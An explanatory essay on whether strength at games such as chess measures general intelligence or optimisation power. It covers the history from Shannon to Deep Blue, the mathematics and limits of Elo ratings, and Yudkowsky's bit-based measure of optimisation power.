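# Does Strength at Games Measure General Intelligence or Optimisation Power?

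## Why games were taken as a test of intelligence

Game strength is how well a player scores against other players under a game's standard rules and starting position. Chess players express it as an Elo rating, a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. Engines, programs built to play a particular game, have ratings too. The best chess engines now play at about 3600 Elo, according to Friedel (2026) in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. The former world champion Kasparov wrote in an editorial that the human championship no longer involves the strongest players on the planet.

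Since the 1950s, people have treated a machine's strength at games as a sign of some broader ability. Some took it as a sign of general intelligence, the ability to do well across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Others take it as a sign of optimisation power, roughly the ability to bring about outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely. Most of this history concerns chess.

### Why chess

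Interest in machines that play games is older than computers. In 1770 the engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton that toured Europe for decades with a human player hidden inside. Audiences cared because they already associated chess with intellect. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes a culture that treated chess skill as such a strong indicator of general intelligence that early advertisements for programmers asked for it. Philosophy also played a part, according to the Computer History Museum, because the founders of AI inherited a tradition that ranked logic and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social skill.

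The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He gave four reasons to start with chess. The moves and the goal are sharply defined, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, the discrete board suits a digital machine, and people generally think that skilful play requires thinking. A working chess machine, he argued, would therefore force people either to admit that a machine can think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

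In *A Chess-Playing Machine*, Shannon (1950) made the modest claim that games against people would give a clear measure of the machine's ability "in this type of reasoning". He called the chess problem unimportant in itself but hoped the techniques would carry over to circuit design, telephone routing and translation.

Other games had equally clear rules, but Ensmenger attributes the choice of chess to its notation, library of recorded games, tournament circuit and numerical ratings. Chess programmers could show measurable progress year after year, while researchers working on language or deduction had nothing comparable. This was a good reason to use chess as a benchmark, but it has no bearing on whether chess measures intelligence or something else.

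### Looking ahead in a game

A chess game tree shows every legal move from a position, every legal reply to each of those moves, and so on until all the games have ended. A player who had the whole tree could play perfectly by working backward from the finished games, but the tree is too large to compute. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves per side, which gives around 10^120 variations. A machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

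So a program has to stop searching early and estimate. Search means exploring part of the tree of possible moves before choosing one. Position evaluation means assigning a number to a position, usually one where the search stops, to estimate which side stands better. Shannon's sample evaluation counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of moves available.

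To combine the two, the program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for it. Write $P$ for the position, $M_i$ for White's possible moves, $M_{ij}$ for Black's replies to each, and $f$ for the evaluation. White plays the move that achieves

$$\max_i \min_j f(M_{ij}M_iP).$$

In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the move worth +1. A deeper search alternates between White's best moves and Black's best replies in the same way.

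Shannon also gave a position that shows why search depth matters. White gives up a rook with check, then the queen with check, then delivers checkmate with a knight. Once Black has taken both pieces, White has lost fourteen pawns' worth of material. A program that stopped searching there and counted material would reject the line, although searching one more move would find the mate. Amateurs often miss such combinations, but Shannon expected a machine to find them easily if they ended within its computing range.

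He still thought that a program examining every move to a fixed depth would be slow and weak, since looking three moves ahead for each side already meant about a billion evaluations. Human masters considered far fewer positions. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud over a position, in one typical case the master considered 44 positions in all. Strong play seemed to depend on something like judgement about which few lines deserved attention.

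### What people predicted

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who built an early chess program, wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger, who quotes the line from a later article by Simon and William Chase, notes that the 1958 paper made this conditional on the machine making good moves for the right reasons, through a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

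The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter started from a similar premise but made a different forecast. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry. Davis remembered finding this far-fetched even at the time in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

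In 1989, a French magazine asked Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, whether a computer would ever hold the title. Two top grandmasters had already lost to machines. Kasparov replied, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" (translated by Winter in *Chess and Computers*). He said no program would ever surpass human intelligence, which he said included intuition and imagination, and asked whether the interviewer could picture a machine writing a novel.

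Chess players were more divided than this suggests. Winter also reprints a 1968 column in which Bobby Fischer, a future world champion, expected a computer to become champion eventually, since "it can't be as hard as getting a man on the moon". Fischer treated this as an engineering problem, without relying on a theory of the mind, and his prediction proved more accurate than the others.

Newell, Shaw, Simon, Hofstadter and (on a natural reading) Kasparov all believed that if a machine beat the best humans at chess, it must have something close to human intelligence. They disagreed about whether and when a machine would beat them.

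### Deep Blue and the let-down

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997, with Kasparov resigning the sixth and final game after 19 moves. Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* records that in their first match, in February 1996, Deep Blue won the opening game but lost the match 4–2. According to Friedel, who was part of Kasparov's team, no machine had beaten a world champion in standard tournament play before the rematch. Kasparov wanted a deciding match but did not get one, and Deep Blue never played again, ChessBase reports.

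The machine relied on search, examining about 200 million positions a second. At that rate it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, compared with the 44 that de Groot's master examined.

Hofstadter had already changed his mind after the opening game of the 1996 match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review. He thought no less of Kasparov, but argued that a machine can bypass deep thinking at chess, just as people can fly without flapping wings. A commentary in Time made the same argument about calculators. People use their minds to do arithmetic, but calculators can do it too, so everyone concludes that it doesn't need a mind.

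Davis, writing between the two matches, said that Deep Blue ran on the "narrowest possible principles". It could not answer questions such as what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. This is a little unfair, since Deep Blue was not built to answer questions. His stronger point was that the program had no capacity for learning or abstraction. In *AI as Sport*, John McCarthy (1997), one of the founders of AI, called the win the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and also a major sporting event. He also criticised the field as a whole. In a passage that Ensmenger quotes, he wrote that if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race, they would have some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

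In the opening game of their 1996 match, the computer offered Kasparov a pawn, and he could see no forced way for it to win the pawn back. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move", and in Time's *THE DAY THAT I SENSED A NEW KIND OF INTELLIGENCE* he described it as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. Kasparov was the person best placed to judge the move. But Shannon had said in 1950 that plain calculation would produce sacrifices that look brilliant, and the move itself doesn't show what process produced it.

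Most commentators had a decent reason for restricting their concept of thinking when faced with Shannon's choice, although doing so invites the complaint that people raise the bar each time a machine clears it. The old conditional rested on the premise that calculation alone could never be enough and a machine would need something like a master's judgement. Deep Blue showed that this premise was false, and it is reasonable to give up a conclusion when its premise fails. But the match is weaker evidence than it may seem that strength at games is unrelated to general intelligence. A single counterexample refutes the claim that only a generally intelligent player could win, but leaves open whether strong players usually have wider abilities, and whether a machine that became strong by some other route might have them too.

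Kasparov has since changed his mind. In the 2026 interview that Friedel excerpts, he says that chess turned out to be relatively easy for machines, while picking up an object, which a toddler does easily, was extraordinarily hard.

### A chessboard and a small shop

A closed environment has fixed rules, a known list of moves and an agreed way to score the result. In an open environment, the available actions, the relevant facts and often the goal are not fully specified in advance.

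Shannon's mating position occurs in a closed environment. He encoded everything that matters about a position as 64 whole numbers between −6 and +6, plus a few facts such as whose turn it is and whether the kings and rooks have moved. White has a short list of legal moves, and checkmate ends the game with a result that neither player can dispute.

The owner of a small shop can look ahead as a chess player does, but has no definite set of moves to search and no settled equivalent of "a queen is worth nine". If umbrellas aren't selling, the owner could cut the price, ring another supplier, move them to the door, start selling coffee or close on Mondays, and nobody could list every option. A price rise would help this month's takings but might lose goodwill next year, and no rule fixes how much goodwill a pound is worth. The current state of the shop is also uncertain, because the stock ledger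 shows twelve umbrellas while the shelf holds nine, and two regular customers have stopped coming without saying why.

Mind Matters' *Are Computers That Win at Chess Smarter Than Geniuses?* sums up the contrast by saying that in chess and Go "the map is the territory". The site belongs to a centre that argues for human exceptionalism, and the article concludes that computers are not creative and handle ambiguity badly. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a difference between two environments doesn't by itself show a limit on what a machine can do in either of them. The phrase does describe the environments well, though, and the missing umbrellas are a case where the map and the territory differ.

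The difference also affects how a system can learn. In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. In a closed environment, the rules let it play as many games as the computer has time for, each with a definite result. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's DeepMind launched in 2017, trained this way and then beat an earlier version, AlphaGo, 100–0, according to Mind Matters. A shop has no such rules, so someone would first have to simulate the customers and suppliers, and the system would learn the simulation's mistakes too.

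Tasks vary in how open they are. In poker, players can't see their opponents' cards, but the rules are fixed and there is a score. A shop with one product, one supplier and an owner who cares only about this week's cash would be much closer to a game than most shops.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue about games and intelligence often run together three claims.

The most modest claim is that strength at a game shows skill at that game. This is close to true by definition, but too few results can still mislead, so the claim needs enough results against enough different opponents under standard conditions. Ensmenger points out that Deep Blue's 1997 match consisted of six games against one opponent, too few for an Elo rating.

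A bolder claim is that game strength shows a general capacity. Supporting it requires evidence from outside the game. Either strong players must do better than weak ones at unrelated tasks, by more than their schooling or practice explains, or training at the game must produce transfer, meaning that learning one task improves performance at another. Researchers need to gather this evidence separately for people and for machines, because Kasparov and Deep Blue reached similar results by very different means. Championship chess is not sufficient evidence by itself, because Deep Blue reached that level without the general intelligence that Hofstadter had argued it would require.

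Another claim is that game strength predicts success in open environments. To test it, researchers would have to rank systems by game strength and check whether the ranking holds in work such as running a shop, preferably comparing game strength with other predictors such as experience in the trade. This claim could be false even if the general-capacity claim is true, since a very clever newcomer can go bankrupt because they don't know the suppliers. Game strength might also predict success without general ability, as when a narrow planning program is excellent at scheduling deliveries. The researchers would also need to choose a measure of success beforehand, which is difficult in an open environment because what counts as doing well is often still undecided.

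## What a game rating measures

An Elo rating is a forecast of results. Take two players with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, and count a win as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero. Player A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings make the exponent zero, so each player's expected score is 50%. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-0.25})$, about 64%. A lead of 400 gives $1/(1+0.1)$, about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives $1/(1+0.01)$, about 99%. The first 400 rating points of a lead add 41 percentage points to the expected score, and the next 400 add only eight. Very large gaps are hard to check directly because the weaker player hardly ever scores.

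Arpad Elo built the system on the assumption that a player's performance varies from game to game along a normal curve, and the US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). The formula above uses a very similar curve. After each game, the player's rating changes by a fixed step multiplied by the actual score minus the expected score. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives 16 and 32 as the usual steps. With a step of 16, a player with an expected score of 64% gains about 6 points for a win and loses about 10 for a defeat.

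A game rating is calculated from results without examining the moves, so two players can have the same rating for different reasons. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, has weaker settings for practice, in which it still searches deeply but often picks a worse move at random. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) puts the lowest setting at about 1320. A human amateur with the same rating may play a worse move because they never noticed the good one.

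The expected score also combines wins, draws and losses into one number. A player can score 64% with 64 wins and 36 losses, or with 28 wins and 72 draws. In correspondence chess, draws become more likely as players get stronger, and *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that the old Elo-based system got little information from them. The relation between ratings and draws can also change over time. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) found that about 24% of classical games were draws before the pandemic and about 28% afterwards, although the spread of ratings barely changed. The share of draws rose within the same pairings of players, so the same two ratings came to predict a different mix of results.

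### The pool, the clock and the starting position

The formula uses only the difference between ratings. If a federation added 500 points to every member's rating, every forecast would stay the same. The level of a rating therefore has no meaning outside the pool of players who produced it.

The pool of players behind a rating matters most when people compare machines with humans. *Giraffe* (2015) put the best engines above 3200 but warned that there were too few official games between humans and computers to link the two pools accurately. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) similarly notes that engine lists, the international chess federation (FIDE) and private test matches against Stockfish all use the same units, but an 1800 in one is not equivalent to an 1800 in another.

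Ratings also depend on the time limit and the starting position. CCRL, a group of volunteers who run engine tournaments, publishes separate lists for different conditions. For its Fischer random list, where the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order, CCRL (2026) specifies 40 moves in two minutes on a particular processor. Another list, Chess324, uses a different set of altered starting positions. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) includes these ratings for engines that appear on both lists.

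| Engine | Fischer random | Chess324 |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 | 3822 |
| Stockfish 18 | 4093 | 3829 |
| Berserk 14 | 4040 | 3764 |
| Dragon 3.3 | 3998 | 3734 |
| Halogen 16 | 3895 | 3708 |

Stockfish 18 is rated 264 points lower on one list than on the other, though it is the same program. The gaps between engines mostly vary less. Dragon is 95 points behind Stockfish on both lists, and Berserk is 53 behind on one and 65 on the other. Halogen is an exception, 198 behind on one list and 121 on the other. The top two engines swap places, but their margins of error overlap on both lists, so the swap may be due to chance.

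### Whether progress looks linear or exponential

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten was arguing against the idea that AI progress would soon explode. He had pointed out that the Elo ratings of the best chess programs had grown roughly linearly for decades, even though computers had improved exponentially. Some readers replied that linear growth in Elo was really exponential growth in quality, an objection Felten took up in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*.

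He conceded the mathematics. Define a new rating by exponentiating the old one, $X = 10^{R/400}$, which he calls ExpElo. The Elo formula then becomes

$$E_A = \frac{X_A}{X_A + X_B}.$$

Elo ratings can be converted to a scale that uses the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference and makes the same forecast for every game. Felten gives the historical growth rate as about 50 Elo points a year. On the ratio scale, that is growth by a factor of about 1.33 each year, or tenfold every eight years. The same results therefore form a straight line on the Elo scale and an exponential curve on the ratio scale.

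Felten still thought Elo was the more natural measure. It came first, chess officials adopted it, and the US federation sorts its players into classes 200 points wide. These are reasons to call Elo customary, but they don't seem to bear on how much ability a rating represents. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76% whether the players are rated 1200 and 1400 or 3400 and 3600. We can't infer from this that rising from 3400 to 3600 takes the same amount of new skill as rising from 1200 to 1400, or any particular multiple of it.

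One reader, Sami Liedes, went further and said that we have only an ordering of players, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably correct for chess. Liedes overstates it a little, since results also show how often one player beats another. But he is right about growth rates, because game results don't determine whether to use differences or ratios, and Felten's contrast between exponential computing and linear chess depends on that choice.

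### The rating of a perfect player

Felten had another argument, which holds on either scale. Progress has to level off because nobody can play better than perfectly. He thought the best programs were already close to perfect play.

He imagines a player, Alice, who makes a non-optimal move 1% of the time, in games that last fifty moves for each side. She makes one error every two games on average, so he assumes she plays half of her games without error. In those games she takes half the points against a perfect opponent. Even if she loses all the rest, she scores 25% overall, which puts her rating at most about 200 points below a perfect player's.

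The step from an average of half an error per game to half the games being error-free is slightly wrong. Some games will contain two or more errors, so more than half must contain none. If errors occur independently, the share of error-free games is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60.5%. Alice then scores at least 30%, and the gap shrinks to about 145 points. If her errors cluster in difficult games, even more of her games are error-free. The correction supports Felten's argument because it brings the ceiling closer to Alice's rating.

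Whether every error loses depends on what counts as an error. Felten calls a move optimal if it leads to the best possible outcome of the game. If chess is a draw with best play, which strong engines' results suggest but nobody has proved, then an error in a drawn position is a move that turns the draw into a loss. A perfect opponent will never give the draw back, so the first error loses under this strict definition. People who analyse games with an engine usually count any move that lowers the evaluation as an error, and many such moves leave the game drawn. Under that looser definition, Alice would score more than 30%, and the ceiling would be even closer. Felten's lower limit on her score holds under either definition.

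The 1% is a shakier assumption, because how often Alice goes wrong depends on the positions she faces, and her opponent helps to choose those. An engine author who posts as cosmobobak distinguishes two kinds of optimal player. The first chooses arbitrarily among the moves that don't worsen the theoretical result, and Stockfish would easily hold it to a draw. The second maximises its expected score against the particular opponent, even making a theoretical blunder if it knows that the opponent won't punish it. Cosmobobak guesses that the two are thousands of Elo points apart when measured against Stockfish, and expects the second to beat Stockfish from the normal starting position.

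If that guess is roughly right, perfect players can have different ratings. A player who is perfect in the first sense never spoils a won or drawn position, but may not win often, and a rating depends on wins. The second sort of player could push Alice's error rate well above 1% by steering her into positions she handles badly.

Felten cited an estimate from Ken Regan's research that perfect chess play would rate about 3600. He put Stockfish at about 3400 and AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, at perhaps 3500, and expected ratings growth to flatten within a few years. By May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 had a rating of 3792 on the CCRL (2026) blitz list for standard chess. The Fischer random list now includes ratings above 4100.

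CCRL's lists have their own player pools, time controls and openings, so their ratings can't be compared directly with Regan's estimate of 3600 for perfect play. Ratings such as 3792 therefore don't show that engines have exceeded perfect play by 200 or 500 points. Friedel's figure of about 3600 for today's best engines isn't directly comparable with Regan's estimate either, and the match may be a coincidence. The newer ratings are not evidence for or against Regan's ceiling.

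Current methods of testing chess engines make a plateau in ratings harder to see. According to cosmobobak, Stockfish playing itself from the normal starting position would win less than 1% of the time. If a better engine beats a slightly weaker one in 2% of games and draws the rest, it scores 51%, which is worth only 7 Elo points. Testers therefore start games from unbalanced openings, chosen so that the favoured side wins about as often as the other side holds a draw. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides. These games reveal differences in strength that seldom affect results from the normal starting position, so ratings based on them could keep rising after ratings in ordinary chess had levelled off.

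A better test of Felten's idea would count errors directly. A correspondence player who commented on his post suggested using endgames with seven pieces or fewer, since tables of perfect play exist for all of them. Researchers could turn off an engine's access to the tables and see how often it makes a mistake. That would give a true error rate, but only for a small part of the game.

### When one number is not enough

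The Elo formula commits its users to a strong assumption about how results combine. Leave draws aside, and suppose that A beats B twice for every loss, while B beats C three times for every loss. The odds multiply, so A must beat C six times for every loss. Balduzzi and colleagues state the general condition. With $p_{ij}$ for the probability that player $i$ beats player $j$, a set of Elo ratings can reproduce the probabilities exactly only if, for every three players,

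$$\frac{p_{ik}}{p_{ki}} = \frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} \times \frac{p_{jk}}{p_{kj}}.$$

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so the three get equal Elo ratings. Elo therefore gives each side a 50% chance in pairings where the winner is certain. Results like these form a cycle, and a game without cycles is called transitive.

Cycles also make ratings depend on which players are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player's rating rises if the pool contains many copies of an opponent it beats. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors pool has one rock, one paper and two scissors, and all four players meet equally often, rock wins two of its three pairings and paper wins only one. The fitted ratings put rock about 180 points above paper and give it an expected score of 74% against paper, even though rock always loses to paper.

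They also found a cycle in real data from eight Go programs. It involved Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one with a policy network, which proposes moves.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

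Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each program two extra numbers, $a$ and $b$, and added the term $a_i b_j - b_i a_j$ to the rating difference. The term changes sign when the players swap places, so it can represent a cycle. With this term, the model predicted all three favourites correctly. Adding numbers usually improves the fit to the same data, but no set of single ratings could have predicted all three.

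*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people actually play are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling. The top is narrow at the bottom, among players who lose to everyone, wide in the middle, where many different styles beat one another, and narrow again near perfect play.

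They tested this on nine games, including Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and a tiny version of Go. For most of the games, they made about 1,000 agents by varying how far standard search programs looked ahead, and included some that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. They then played the agents against one another and sorted them into clusters. The first cluster held the agents that make up an optimal mixture against the whole field. They removed those agents, found the optimal mixture among the rest, and repeated the process. A large cluster means that many agents are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. Clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top, except in Blotto, a game theorists use to study how to divide forces between battlefields, where clusters kept growing as play improved.

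Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. The proof uses contrived players that encode an identity number in their opening moves. Once both have identified themselves, they look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. The theorem shows that enormous cycles exist among all possible ways of playing Go, but not that a rating list of people trying to win would contain them.

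Human games are better evidence for that. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used more than a billion games from Lichess and another chess server and found the spinning-top shape there too. Cycles were most common at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700 and became rarer above and below that range. Most players also have ratings in that range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles help to keep them stuck there. The overlap is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the cycles cause players to cluster there or the clustering causes the cycles. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

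Elo can rank players wrongly even when there are no cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe three players with a clear order. For example, suppose the first beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. The first player is the best, since it beats each of the others more often than not. But its average score is 55%, while the second player's is 70% because it beats the third so often. When everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo ranks players by average score, so it puts the second player first.

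One remedy is to give each player a consistency $v$ as well as a strength $u$, so that the odds depend on $v_i v_j(u_i - u_j)$. A very consistent player nearly always beats weaker opponents and nearly always loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player's results stay closer to even.

Bertrand and colleagues tested for transitivity in 4.7 million Lichess games between highly rated players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, their method found a fully transitive order. StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 meetings. The chess result suggests that strong players can be ranked, though it covers only a select group who play each other often. It also supports a weaker assumption than Elo's, because players can have a definite order even if the distances between them don't add up.

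### Is there a real scale underneath?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, defended the idea of a common scale of chess skill in a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (November 2025). Mr. Humman, a small-town club player, thinks that all "top-tier" players, himself included, have different strengths and that none is simply better than another. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. Tessa, another character, calculates that he would need a rating of about 2330 to have that chance, and he loses the game without learning anything from it.

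The first of Tessa's two arguments is that Elo ratings don't require players to have some internal quantity that the rating measures. They only require that clearly unequal players usually fall into a consistent order, so that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, we can infer something about how the first would do against the third. Chess results follow this pattern, though they might not have.

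Her second argument tries to explain why by comparing the moves two players would probably make in every position that might come up between them. For each position, an arrow points to the player with the better move, and it is longer if the move is much better. The arrows won't all agree, since Humman may know one opening unusually well. But if nine in ten point to his rival, the rival is the better player, and the difference in their ratings summarises the arrows.

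Within days, the blogger apriiori replied with *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, which continues the story with a being from outside Tessa's universe, who asks her what makes one move better than another. Engines rate moves differently, and the same engine's rating can change when it runs for longer. The best move also depends on the opponent. Elite players study their next opponent's habits and may choose an opening that an engine rates 0.3 of a pawn worse, because the opponent won't have prepared for it. Comparing players position by position leaves out their skill at choosing which positions to reach. Humman's rival plays Humman's favourite opening badly, but this doesn't matter if he can defend against it and play something else himself.

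In theory, there is one objective standard for judging chess moves. Because every game must end, each position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, and a move that turns a win into a draw is a mistake against any opponent. This standard is too coarse for Tessa's arrows, which have lengths. apriiori adds that a theoretically losing move can be the better choice. The winning move might begin with a queen sacrifice and need twenty exact moves to follow, while the losing move might have a refutation that no human would find. He guesses that such cases are exceptions, but not extremely rare.

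A commenter on Yudkowsky's story gave a stronger counterexample, involving two programs that never make a theoretical error. Bot A chooses whichever sound move is hardest for a human to answer. Bot B offers a draw whenever the position is drawn, and otherwise avoids giving its opponent chances to go wrong. If chess is a draw, Bot A beats humans every time, while Bot B draws with all of them, including beginners. The commenter thinks Bot B might never reach 1000 on a popular chess site. Neither program ever plays an objectively worse move than the other, yet their ratings would be thousands of points apart. Elo differences therefore can't simply summarise objective move quality.

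This refutes Tessa's explanation but not her first argument. Bot B isn't really trying to win, whereas the people on a rating list mostly are. apriiori accepts that Elo and engine evaluations work most of the time, and Bertrand and colleagues' Lichess results also suggest this. Humman is wrong about himself and the Master on either account.

The commenters were less sure about his idea that style matters more at the top. One objected that, according to the spinning top picture, cycles should become rarer as play improves. Another replied that two players picked at random usually differ so much in skill that style hardly counts, whereas the world's best are so close in skill that style can decide a match. That commenter noted that classical chess, blitz and Fischer random have different best players, while at Humman's club the visiting Master would win at all three.

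## Converting game strength into optimisation power

An Elo rating compares players with one another, whereas optimisation power compares an outcome with what would probably have happened if nothing had been aiming for it. In two blog posts in the autumn of 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure optimisation power.

The calculation needs two ingredients. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best by the optimiser's own lights. The other is a baseline, the assumed distribution of outcomes without the optimiser. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. For example, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) takes someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, so a random pick would do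 as well one time in four. The negative base-2 logarithm of a quarter is 2, so the achievement is worth 2 bits. In general,

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x),$$

where $P$ is the probability under the baseline. The best of the eight outcomes is worth 3 bits and the worst is worth zero, since any pick does at least as well. Each extra bit halves the target, and 20 bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the quantity as the surprise an observer would feel at the result if they believed that no optimiser was around.

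Someone who picks among the eight outcomes at random still averages about 1.1 bits, so a single good result is weak evidence of skill.

### Bits for a game of chess

Suppose that without any optimisation a chess game is equally likely to end in a win, a draw or a loss. A win is then worth $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. A draw is worth 0.6 bits, because two of the three results are at least as good, and a loss is worth nothing.

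We can instead count sequences of moves, using Shannon's figures of 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves per side. If only one of the 30 moves preserves the win on each turn, a player who picks legal moves at random wins with probability $30^{-40}$. The same win then comes to $40 \times \log_2 30$, or about 196 bits.

That figure is sensitive to how moves are counted. If three moves in 30 are good enough, it falls to 133 bits. If the rules added 30 useless moves to every position, it would rise to 236, though a competent player would find the game no harder. Tim Tyler, a persistent critic in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, made the same complaint about software, arguing that someone looking for the best compression of the human genome faces much the same problem whether the search covers programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten.

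The baseline could be a random mover, a club player who finds a good enough move 90% of the time, or a player whose chances against the same opponent come from the Elo formula.

| Baseline | Bits for one win |
|---|---|
| Win, draw and loss equally likely | 1.6 |
| A player as strong as the opponent, no draws | 1.0 |
| A player 800 points weaker than the opponent, no draws | 6.7 |
| A player who finds a good enough move 90% of the time, over 40 moves | 6.1 |
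| Random legal moves, one in 30 good enough, over 40 moves | 196 |

The jump from 1.6 bits to 196 comes from the change of baseline, not from the switch from results to moves. If a random mover has a $30^{-40}$ chance of winning, a win is worth 196 bits even when the only outcomes listed are win, draw and loss. Treating those three results as equally likely assumes a baseline player who wins a third of the time. The outcome space matters because people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever outcomes they list.

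The table does not include the winner's own rating, so a lucky novice and Stockfish earn the same number of bits for the same win. Strength matters only through how often a player wins. If the baseline player is level with the opponent and draws are ignored, a player 400 points stronger than the opponent averages 0.91 bits a game, and a player 800 points stronger averages 0.99. However strong the player becomes, the average cannot exceed 1 bit unless the opponents get stronger too.

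One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that "figuring out the 'default' distribution is the entire problem". This default, or baseline, has to reflect the circumstances, because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Choosing it therefore already involves much of the work of judging difficulty. The baseline also has to exclude the optimiser but keep the rest of the world. This is fairly easy in chess, where one can replace the player and keep the same board and opponent.

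### From a predictable win to a general capacity

Deep Blue's opponent could predict that it will win much more easily than they could predict its moves or the final position. *Optimization* contrasts this with a billiard table, where normally the only way to work out where the balls will stop is to follow every collision.

The argument from game strength to a general capacity starts with an observer who can foresee a chess player's win but not the moves. The observer must be relying on knowledge of the player's goal and a belief that the player is good at reaching it, rather than on a list of the player's habits. The same reasoning applies outside chess. A passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict the arrival but not the turns. Yudkowsky expects that if he knows something about a powerful intelligence's preferences, he can predict that events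 will reach an outcome it ranks highly, but not how. On this view, a strong chess engine shows, in a narrow and well-defined setting, the ability that would make an agent powerful anywhere.

A predictable ending isn't enough to make something an optimiser, though. A coin that always lands heads has one, but "it always lands heads" already describes the coin completely, and giving it a goal would predict nothing more. Yudkowsky therefore requires that a description in terms of goals shorten the observer's whole account of events, and that no better description leave goals out. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, gives a harder case. A bottle cap keeps the water within a tiny part of the space it could otherwise reach, yet few people would call the cap an optimiser. According to the page, the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

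The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that almost any behaviour could count as optimising some preference. Yudkowsky answered that a guess about preferences is justified only if it helps to predict what happens next. The difficulty remains in chess, because the rules define winning but can't make a player want to win. Bot B, the imaginary program that keeps offering draws, would have a low rating, but if it prefers draws, it is an excellent optimiser.

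Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected to treating the bits as a direct measure of evidence. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, someone who barely beats a beginner is probably not getting help from Stockfish, even though a player making random moves would hardly ever win. We have to compare how likely the outcome is under the baseline with how likely it would be if an optimiser were at work.

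With these repairs, the argument gives us a common unit for describing the chess player and the driver, but still no reason to think that the chess player can drive.

### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a gap between optimisation power and intelligence. When Hanson asked what separated optimisation power from wealth and political power, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't directly equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and he defended that definition the next day in a post with that title.

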